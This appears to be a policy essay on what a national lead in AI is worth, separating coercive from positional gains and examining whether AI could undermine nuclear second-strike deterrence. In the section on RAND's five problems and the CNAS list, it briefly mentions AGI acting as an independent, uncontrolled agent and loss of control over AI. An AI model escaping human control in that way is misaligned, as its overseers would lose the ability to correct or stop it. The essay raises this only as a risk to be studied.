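# What a Lead in AI Is Worth, and How Much of It a Rival's Defences Can Deny

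## What could a country gain from leading in AI, and which gains depend on harming a rival?

A country or bloc has a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when it is ahead of others in building the most capable AI systems or in using them. In 2026 the United States is ahead and China is second, and most writing on the subject is about those two. The reasoning applies to any pair of countries, so this section refers to a leader and a rival.

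A country that leads in AI could use it against a rival, for example to break into the rival's networks or take something by force. It could also grow richer, learn more and gain prestige without doing anything to the rival. Good defences are the obvious answer to attacks and threats. It is much less clear whether they help against the leader's other gains, and the answer affects how much a country that is behind should fear staying behind.

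### What an AI lead is

Researchers usually express the lead in months. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

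Other measures make the lead look smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap in model performance as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A gap this small can be consistent with a six-month lead, since a model a few percent behind on a test may still be at the level American laboratories reached half a year earlier. Samm Sacks, a researcher quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), called the gap "narrow and fragile".

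The value of a lead also depends on what the leader is ahead in. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China: to invent better models, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries build on, and to cut corners on safety. They would rather nobody won the last. They give the United States a narrow edge in inventing models but judge its position weaker in the other races, and point out that China leads the world in installing industrial robots. Wang adds that China has built nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity-generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States.

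Forecasts of what a lead could be worth depend mostly on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several, most of which describe a system that performs valuable tasks at least as well as a human could, across a general range of work, and with some autonomy. Superintelligence is a higher standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

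An intelligence explosion could widen a lead in AI, while diffusion shrinks it. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, so the leader pulls further ahead and a gap of months might become a qualitative difference in capability. In diffusion, others acquire the leader's technology through trade, copying, theft or independent rediscovery. Wang reports, for example, that Chinese engineers stayed close to the American laboratories for a time through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

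### Why governments speak of dominance

American policy has used the language of dominance since January 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order committing the country to "sustain and enhance" its global AI dominance. The policy sentence, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, names human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes. A country can flourish without anyone else doing worse, but competitiveness is measured against other countries, and security may mean either safety from threats or the power to make them.

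The White House's *AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, again groups economic and security gains together. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both kinds of benefit. In a preamble quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

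The phrase was still in use in June 2026, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said that the United States would continue "to dominate globally". But most of the order it summarises deals with cybersecurity. Federal agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for protecting their systems, and a new clearinghouse is to find and fix software flaws at scale. The government expected to stay ahead, but it was evidently also preparing for attacks on its utilities.

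Leading in AI does not guarantee any of these gains. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to tasks that matter, at a lower cost than the alternatives, to gain wealth, power or influence. The report also cautions against reading American ambitions into Chinese policy. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

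### Punishment, denial and resilience

Deterring an attack means persuading the attacker that the costs and risks outweigh the benefits. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) set out to join the theories of deterrence and defence, which strategists had kept apart. Later writers credit Snyder with distinguishing deterrence by punishment, in which the defender threatens to inflict harm far greater than any gain the attacker could make, from deterrence by denial, in which the defender makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Snyder was thinking of land, and Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, quote a formulation from 1960 about forces that "can block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains".

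Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, success is worth *V* to the attacker, and the attacker loses *C* by attacking, including any losses from retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 0.8, *V* at 100 and *C* at 20, the attacker expects to gain 60. The defender can deter the attack by threatening punishment that would raise *C* above 80, or by denial, which lowers *p*. If better defences reduce *p* to 0.1, the attacker expects to lose 10, and the defender has not had to threaten retaliation.

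Deterrence theory has focused on punishment, mainly because Cold War strategists were thinking about nuclear weapons, against which there was little defence. But *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) sets out demanding requirements for punishment. The defender needs weapons that can reach the attacker and get past its defences, and it must be clear how much the defender cares and what would trigger retaliation. Cyberattacks make these requirements harder to meet because the victim may not know whom to punish, whereas a firewall can block an intruder without identifying them.

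Denial also keeps some value if deterrence fails. Zilincik and Sweijs give the example of India, which had placed troops in difficult Himalayan terrain to deny China any gains along the border. China attacked anyway in September 1967, could not gain ground, and withdrew.

Resilience is the ability to keep working under attack and to recover quickly. The US Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* lists it as a separate logic of deterrence, alongside denial and cost imposition, and gives the example of satellite constellations with enough spares that an early strike on them would achieve little. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, said in remarks published by US Indo-Pacific Command that military networks are too vast to defend at every point, so they have to keep working through disruption. In the arithmetic above, resilience mostly lowers *V*, because even if the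 intruder gets in, an hour-long blackout is worth much less to the attacker than a month-long one.

Protection and resilience both leave an attacker with little gain, and together they are called *defensive denial* here. Zilincik and Sweijs define denial more broadly, as frustrating an adversary's military power by any means, including destroying that power before anyone can use it. One of their cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Defensive denial excludes such attacks, and so excludes proposals to deter a race by sabotaging a competitor's AI projects. It also excludes *input denial*, the withholding of chips, models, markets or materials to slow another country's AI. American limits on chip exports to China are input denial, since they restrict China's supply of chips but do not protect American infrastructure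 such as power stations.

### Three kinds of gain

A *coercive payoff* is a gain the leader gets only by threatening or harming the rival, including anything it takes by force. Suppose the leader's AI is exceptionally good at finding flaws in the software that controls electricity networks, and the leader tells the rival to abandon a territorial claim or lose power in its largest cities. If the rival gives way, the leader has gained territory through its threat. If the rival had already repaired the software, kept manual controls as a backup and practised restarting the grid, the threat would be much weaker, because a government that expects to restore power the same day has little reason to surrender anything.

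A *positional payoff* is a gain in wealth, knowledge or status relative to the rival that doesn't require threatening or harming it. The simplest example is a larger share of world output. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year, of which the leader produces 25 and the rival 20. If AI doubles the leader's output to 50 and everyone else's stays the same, world output rises to 125. The leader's share then rises from 25% to 40%, and the rival's falls from 20% to 16%, even though the rival still produces 20 units.

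An *absolute gain* is an improvement in a country's own condition, whatever happens to others. If AI finds a cure for a disease, the leading country's patients benefit just as much whether or not the rival's patients get it.

One technology can yield all of these kinds of gain. The new medicine may also bring export earnings and scientific prestige, which are positional. The general-purpose model that helped to find it might be equally good at finding flaws in a power grid.

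The claim to be tested is that a rival's defences can shrink the leader's coercive payoffs but leave its positional payoffs unchanged. The grid example makes it plausible that defences can shrink the coercive payoffs. The positional payoffs should be unaffected because repairing control software in one country does not slow economic growth in another. If both parts of the claim hold, the *reach of defensive denial*, the share of the leader's total payoff that the rival's defences can remove, has a limit that more spending on defence cannot raise.

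Defences that hold against human hackers might fail against a far more capable AI, in which case the leader could still gain by coercing its rival. The leader might also turn its extra wealth into weapons, which can be called *conversion*. Gains that the rival's defences did nothing to block would then let the leader threaten it later.

### The nearest divisions in the literature

"Coercive payoff" and "positional payoff" are not standard terms. The closest established division comes from RAND, the American policy research organisation, where Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper in February 2025 on the national security problems AGI poses. Mitre presented the argument to the US Senate the next month. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) begins by asking what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model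 equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans.

Mitre's first problem is the "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in cyberspace. The second is a systemic shift in the instruments of national power, which changes the global balance as states adopt AGI at scale. Mitre draws on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, which suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than having invented it. The remaining problems have less to do with what a leader gains. AGI might help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, it might act as an independent and uncontrolled agent, and pursuing it might make the world less stable, since governments could act on mistaken beliefs about how close a competitor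 is to achieving it.

The wonder weapon fits the coercive category well, because its value lies in what it could do to an enemy. The systemic shift is harder to classify. Mitre's examples are mostly military, such as the contest between forces that hide and forces that find them, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones. A country that benefits from those changes has more power to coerce, even though no single weapon gave it that power. So Mitre and Predd distinguish a sudden advantage from a broad one, while coercive and positional gains differ in whether they need a threat.

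Others have drawn similar distinctions. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often done more than specific weapons systems to shape the balance of power. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift that balance: economic growth, influence over the world's information, military capability, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval. Growth is positional and military capability is largely coercive, but influence over information could be either, depending on whether the leader merely attracts an audience or uses its reach to damage the rival.

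Bostrom's best-known term, *decisive strategic advantage*, groups technological and other advantages together and means a level of them sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom had in mind an AI or the project that builds it, but the idea applies easily to a country too. The standard is demanding, and it depends on the technology others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may require more than the ability to destroy, since the dominant power might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

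Bostrom's definition covers any route to the advantage, whether a country gets a weapon nobody can resist or grows until it could outspend all the others together. RAND's narrower term, "decisive economic advantage", covers only an economic lead that feeds on itself until the rival's own policies can no longer restore balance. The route matters to a rival choosing what to defend, though it may hardly matter to someone asking only whether domination is possible. A hardened grid obstructs a cyberattack but, if the claim is right, does not slow the leader's growth.

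## How can the two kinds of gain be told apart and measured?

A gain is coercive if the leader would not have it without being able to hurt or frighten the rival. Hurting includes seizure, sabotage and theft as well as killing, so the test imagines a rival whose people, land, networks and property are all out of the leader's reach, and whose government knows it. A gain that would remain in this imaginary case is either absolute or positional. It is absolute if it would be worth as much even if the rival made the same gain, as with a cured disease, and positional if it would be worth less, as with a larger share of world output.

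Conquest is coercive because the leader can take land only from a rival it can hurt. Blackmail is coercive too, even if the leader never harms anyone, because the rival gives in out of fear.

Export earnings pass the test, because foreign customers who buy the leader's software would still want it if the rival were invulnerable. If the leader had opened a market by threatening the rival's government, though, the earnings from that market would be coercive. The classification therefore depends on how the leader obtained the gain. Scientific firsts also pass the test. A laboratory that proves a theorem first has priority however good the rival's defences are, unless it stole part of the proof from the rival's servers.

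Technical standards, the shared rules that let equipment from different makers work together, are harder to classify. Take a common format for messages between AI agents. If other countries adopt the leader's format because most software already uses it, the leader's companies get a head start. That gain is positional, because even an invulnerable rival would have lost the contest to set the standard. But countries that have built on the leader's standard may come to fear losing access to it, and the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade dependence of this kind is a source of power.

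### Taking something and making someone give it up

The test mentions both hurting and frightening because force can work in two ways. The economist Thomas Schelling described them in *Arms and Influence* (1966), the book to which *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) traces the modern study of coercion. Schelling's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which means taking something directly, as in conquest, from coercion, which means making someone hand it over to avoid pain, as in blackmail. A coercive payoff, as defined earlier, includes both brute force and coercion.

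Brute force has to overcome the victim's strength, and it can only achieve things that need no cooperation. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a stunning blow disables a man, but getting him to walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he complies. Similarly, an army could occupy a chip factory and still need some way to make the engineers run it. Threats can achieve more, but only if the victim knows what the other side wants and believes that complying will spare it the pain.

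A defender resists seizure by setting its own strength against the attacker's, and resists blackmail by reducing how much it stands to lose. Retaliation does neither directly, since, as Schelling observed, one side's power to hurt is typically not reduced by the other's power to hurt back. A rival's missiles may make the leader reluctant to attack the rival's hospitals, but they would not keep those hospitals running if the leader attacked anyway.

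Coercive gains are also difficult to measure, because the most successful threats are never carried out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet Schelling points out that the threat of violence made the Danes submit. A researcher who added up the damage would conclude that Germany had gained little there by force. To measure coercion, a researcher has to ask what the weaker side gave up and whether it would have done so without the threat.

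### What makes a gain positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition on which they are scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. Better technology can increase the supply of cars but not of Rembrandts. The goods are "positional" because access to them depends on one's position in something else, usually income. If two houses are for sale in a popular neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them, and doubling everyone's income does not change who those bidders are.

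Other writers have since used the term differently. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift apply the term to goods whose value depends on the owner's place in the distribution, such as education, which helps less in the job market when everyone else has more of it.

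Shares of world output and being first to a discovery are both fixed in Hirsch's sense, because shares always add up to 100% and only one laboratory can be first. Knowledge isn't fixed, since two countries can know the same thing. Prestige depends on comparison, as in Frank's definition, and Tyssedal also counts high status as a positional good in Hirsch's sense. A country's wealth is closest to what Brighouse and Swift describe, because it helps the country outbid others for scarce resources such as advanced chips or the best researchers.

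A rival without envy or fear still has a reason to mind falling behind, because it can be outbid. Tyssedal stresses that people will compete for goods in fixed supply even if they don't care about status. If AI doubles the leader's income while the rival's stays the same, the rival may lose its best scientists to higher salaries, which a firewall can't prevent.

Hirsch described this competition as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Tyssedal considers this only roughly right, because the supply of some positional goods can grow a little. For example, chipmakers can build more factories, so part of the rival's loss may be temporary. The competition can also leave everyone worse off. Hirsch gave the example of applicants who spend longer in education to get the same jobs. Similarly, two countries could spend ever more on AI and finish in the same order.

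### Why a rival might care about relative gains

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states care how much others gain. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states focus mainly on their own absolute gains, which makes cooperation look achievable. Realists thought states also worry about who gains more. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued for the realists that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, discourages cooperation.

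Both camps often relied on the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect but only 3 if both always cooperate, which is why repeated dealings seem to favour cooperation. Miller objects that this assumes both players will be there for the next round, and that if one can eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

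Suppose instead that a deal would give the leader 30 and the rival 20. A rival that cares only about its absolute gain accepts. A rival that dislikes being behind might subtract some multiple of the 10-point gap from its own gain. It then refuses if the multiple is greater than two. In this case, the realist conclusion follows from an assumption about what states want.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. In Powell's model, states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, especially whether one can later use its gains against the other. In the example above, suppose the leader's extra 10 would let it extort 25 from the rival. The rival would end up 5 worse off, so it refuses the deal even though it cares only about its own absolute gains. If better defences limited the extortion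 to 5, the rival would end up 15 better off and would accept.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives two conditions that must both hold for relative gains to block a deal that would benefit both sides. The states must be unable to promise credibly that they won't use their gains to extort more later, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their current bargaining power. Fearon cites Grieco's reply that it is implausible to expect states to divide gains this way as a matter of course. Retaliation in kind, the usual remedy for broken promises, may not work here because the side that has fallen behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

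Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors, because a state that turns down a profitable deal with one may fall behind all the others. AI is closer to the two-state case than most areas of trade are, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

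If Powell is right, a rival that fears the leader's wealth only because of how the leader might use it has much less to fear once it is well defended, even though the gap in wealth is as large as before. In an exchange titled *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

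Rank is an obvious candidate for a gain that defences cannot deny, and Hirsch's bidding contests are another. A government may want its country to be first because its citizens take pride in it, and hardening a power grid does not change a country's rank. It is hard to tell whether a government wants rank for its own sake or fears future extortion, because either motive would lead it to try to stay ahead. American policy documents that call for global dominance are consistent with both. Powell's argument probably explains part of the concern, and the rest would probably persist behind perfect defences.

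### A formula for the leader's payoff

The leader's total payoff can be written as

*V* = *A* + *P* + (1 − *d*)*C*

*A* is the absolute gain and *P* is the positional payoff. *C* is the coercive payoff the leader could get from an undefended rival, and *d* is the share of *C* that the rival's defences prevent, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete protection). *V* is the value of the whole lead, not of a single successful attack. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real country.

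| | Mostly coercive lead | Mostly positional lead |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain, *A* | 20 | 40 |
| Positional payoff, *P* | 20 | 50 |
| Coercive payoff if undefended, *C* | 60 | 10 |
| Total with no defences (*d* = 0) | 100 | 100 |
| Total with good defences (*d* = 0.8) | 52 | 92 |
| Total with perfect defences (*d* = 1) | 40 | 90 |

Both leads are worth 100 against an undefended rival. Defences that block 80% of the coercive payoff remove 48 from the first lead and only 8 from the second, so the reach of defensive denial is 48% for the first and 8% for the second. In general, the reach is *d* × *C* / (*A* + *P* + *C*), so it can never exceed the coercive share of the total. A rival facing the mostly positional lead could never remove more than 10% of its value, however much it spent on defence.

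The rival may not care about the whole total, since it loses nothing when the leader cures a disease. If we leave out *A*, good defences cut the value of the first lead from 80 to 32 and the second from 60 to 52. These figures still measure what the leader gains, and the rival could lose far more. For example, a month-long blackout might do enormous damage but win the leader only a small concession.

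### When an attack stops being worthwhile

In the formula, the coercive payoff shrinks steadily as defences improve, but the cost of attacking creates a threshold. Suppose *C* is 60 and carrying out the threat would cost the leader 15. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − *d*) × 60 is greater than 15, so *d* must be below 0.75. At 0.7 the leader would spend 15 to gain 18, but at 0.8 it would spend 15 to gain 12, so it has no reason to act and the coercive term disappears. The mostly coercive lead is then worth 40, the same as if the defences were perfect.

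Powell (1996) describes a similar effect in a model of war. When the existing division of benefits is close to what fighting would produce, the gains from using force are too small to outweigh the costs. In the mostly positional case, the leader would spend 15 to gain 10, so it would not attack even an undefended rival, and the rival's defences deny it nothing.

The threshold fits seizure better than blackmail. An invasion uses resources, but a threat that works immediately uses almost none, so a leader could bluff even when *d* is above 0.75. The rival would have good reason to call the bluff if it knew that the leader would lose more than it gained by carrying out the threat. The rival might still be wrong, because the leader could decide to accept that loss to make other countries believe its future threats.

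### Where the formula can mislead

Defences cost money, and a rival that spends on them may have less to invest in growth. Take the earlier example in which the leader produces 50 of the world's 125 units of output and the rival produces 20. If the cost of defence reduced the rival's output to 19, the leader's share would rise only from 40% to 40.3%, but a large defence programme could matter more. In the mostly positional case, good defences remove 8 from the leader's payoff. If paying for them added 10 to *P*, the leader would end up with 102, more than it had before the rival defended itself. Some defences pay for themselves, however, because they have other uses. Backup power helps in a storm, and repaired software keeps out ordinary criminals.

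The three terms also affect one another. If the leader seizes a factory, the factory's later output raises the leader's share of world production, so the same conquest could be counted under both *C* and *P*. Fear of attack might drive investors out of the rival's economy and widen the gap in wealth. That part of the gap is coercive by the test, because it would not exist if the rival were invulnerable. The leader could also spend its wealth on arms, so that a positional payoff now adds to the coercive payoff later. Avoiding double counting requires fixing a period and putting each gain under *C* if it depends on hurting or frightening the rival.

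In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) criticised a similar formula of Grieco's, in which a state's utility has one term for absolute gains and one for relative gains. Powell accepts that utility may take this form in a particular model but denies that it does in all of them. Such a formula may be only a "reduced form", which summarises the result of a longer process without showing the process. *P* may also be a reduced form, combining pride, the ability to outbid others and the hope of extorting more later. Suppose 20 of the 50 positional points in the second case came from the hope of extortion. Defences with *d* at 0.8 would cut those 20 to 4, and the lead would be worth 76 instead of 92.

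A single value of *d* also hides differences between targets. A rival might blunt 90% of the harm from an attack on its power grid but only 30% from one on its hospitals, and the leader would presumably threaten the hospitals. The value of *d* also depends on how capable the attacker is. Schelling wrote that how much strength is enough "depends on how much an opponent has", and the same is true of protection. Suppose the rival's defences would blunt 80% of the harm human hackers could do, but only 30% of the harm a much more capable AI could do. The mostly coercive lead would then be worth 82 instead of 52.

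## How far can defences blunt threats of force from an AI leader?

A rival's defences matter most if better AI would let the leader make much stronger threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it could, because superintelligence would be a new weapon and would also speed up every later military innovation. They think a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

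They describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could subdue its adversaries without attacking their nuclear forces, perhaps by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat the nuclear forces too. It might find submarines that now hide in the ocean, locate every mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that stops any retaliation. In the formula above, *C* would then be enormous and *d* close to zero.

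A weakness of the comparison with the Conquistadors is that the Aztecs could not hurt Spain, whereas China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities. Smallpox and thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so their weapons alone do not explain the conquest. Whether an AI leader could have a strategic monopoly depends on whether it could escape nuclear retaliation.

### Why a disarming first strike is hard

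A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate with devastating effect. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to take this ability away from a country that has prepared for an attack. To do so, the AI leader would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or intercept nearly all of those that survived.

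Fearon starts with what no intelligence could do, because if we assume AI could do anything, no policy could guard against it. Some limits come from physics and others from missing information. Suppose a general privately flips a coin to choose between two routes of attack. A superintelligence can't know the route before the order goes out, because it lacks the measurements that would in principle let it calculate how the coin will land.

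A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. AI could help find them, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people working as intended. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators can correct faults as they appear, while a first strike happens only once. The leader could not rehearse the strike against the real target, and it would have no good way to tell whether its simulations were accurate.

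Destroying all of a rival's launchers is hard even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has 200 launchers and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. At 99.9% per launcher it rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one in five chance that at least one survives. In reality, the chances would not be independent. A flaw shared by all the rival's launchers would help the leader, while a mistake in the leader's targeting software could make many strikes miss at once.

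The rival can make its mobile launchers harder to track without matching the leader's AI. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment list several cheap measures in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys that look and move like launchers, or drive the real ones faster. If commanders also choose routes at random, the leader can learn little from past movements about where a launcher will be next.

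The leader might instead attack the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes keeping the computers on those networks physically disconnected from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Even cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

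Missile defence looks harder still. Lalwani notes that the defender has less than half an hour to detect, track and destroy missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they waste, and some newer missiles change course unpredictably. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles, so even a perfect missile defence would not make the leader safe.

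Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. A first strike requires sensor fusion, or combining readings from many instruments into one picture of where the weapons are. Geist argues that this problem is too complex for any computer to solve with the information available. Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far, and caution is reasonable because results about what computers cannot do often concern exact answers to the hardest cases. Many of these results also rest on unproved assumptions. A good approximation may be enough for most purposes, although it might not be enough for a leader that must find every submarine.

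Geist also expects AI to help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the idea as a "fog of war machine" that produces deceptions good enough to cancel out better surveillance. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same device as a possible superweapon, but it seems at least as useful for protecting launchers as for destroying them.

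Nuclear retaliation is punishment, not defensive denial. Hiding submarines, scattering launchers and disconnecting computers are forms of denial that protect the weapons needed to retaliate. Against a nuclear-armed rival, therefore, fear of retaliation does much to limit what the leader can gain from threats, and defences contribute mainly by keeping that fear well founded.

### An auction of risk

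Suppose the rival's deterrent survives, but the leader has a much larger economy and far better conventional forces. Before 1945 those advantages would often have settled a confrontation, because a country's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its army and ultimately on its economy. Fearon compares those contests to wrestling matches. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

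For example, suppose the leader demands that the rival's government step down. The government values its survival at 100, the leader values removing it at 20, and either side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The government would accept up to a 10% risk of war rather than give in, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. The leader would accept only 2%, so it should back down first. Doubling the leader's tanks or national income changes none of these numbers. But if better defences cut the leader's losses in a war to 100, it would accept up to a 20% risk, which is more than the government would accept.

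Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of the population of the United States. Winter-Levy puts those two countries' combined economic advantage over North Korea at about a thousand to one. Yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks make its government quite secure against invasion.

North Korea's example doesn't show how much nuclear weapons would protect a country on their own. North Korea first tested one in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the five decades before that either. China is its ally, and Seoul is close enough to the border to be very vulnerable to conventional missiles. Nuclear weapons have probably made North Korea less dependent on these other protections.

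### How an AI lead could weaken a deterrent

A leader could gain leverage even if it couldn't fully disarm its rival. Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement over how much partial success is worth. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would hardly help the United States, because the remaining 10% would be devastating. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that second view, being able to carry out even an imperfect first strike would let the leader bid higher in the auction above. The disagreement can't be settled by better technology, because it depends on how much loss a government would accept.

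Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that AI could undermine deterrence. The paper argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The attacker needs satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, precise missiles, and perhaps tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and office work and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. More precise missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. A strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of the millions that older plans would have killed, which could weaken the taboo against it.

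Pimpale's measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or what one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the rival would have to spend ten times as much as the leader, so it could no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

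In this example, the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. The evidence on costs supports smaller savings than the "orders of magnitude" Pimpale predicts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration account for between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing, which includes engineering work that AI might do but also welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects bigger savings on military products because of their paperwork and security requirements, which is plausible but hard to quantify. A much richer leader might also be able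 to afford an unfavourable cost ratio.

Speed may matter more than cost. The short essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a country time to build more resilient forces, and that a country without comparable AI will not build them fast enough. Winter-Levy also thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than the rival adapts. If it does, the rival faces a "window of vulnerability". As a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, although the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

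A rival can see new satellites being launched and has years to prepare for a full constellation, but it might not notice that the leader has written better software for analysing the pictures the leader already collects. A software breakthrough is therefore more likely to leave the rival vulnerable for a time, though the leader would still have to trust the software. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country's cities on that claim without having tested it.

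Fearon concedes that AGI could weaken today's second-strike forces and that time lags could matter, especially for the conventional missiles that defend places such as Taiwan. Fearon expects countries to restore their deterrents, but the resulting arms race would be expensive and could be dangerous. For example, launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that are confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed, which is another reason to make those forces hard to destroy.

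A lead of six months or a year would probably not be enough to disarm a country like China or Russia, because the satellites, drones and interceptors needed would take years to build. The main exception is a very fast intelligence explosion, but even then the leader would have to turn designs into working equipment before its rival noticed and responded.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

The closest historical case to a strategic monopoly is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. According to a history of President Harry Truman's nuclear decisions published by CrimeReads, Truman absolutely did not want the bombs used again. Winter-Levy writes that American leaders also doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want another war.

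The nuclear monopoly may still have had some value, since it may have made Stalin more cautious. The arsenal was also still too small to threaten everything the Soviet Union valued, and a different president might have used the monopoly differently. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the first Soviet test surprised even people who had predicted its timing roughly correctly. An AI leader could be equally unsure how long its advantage will last.

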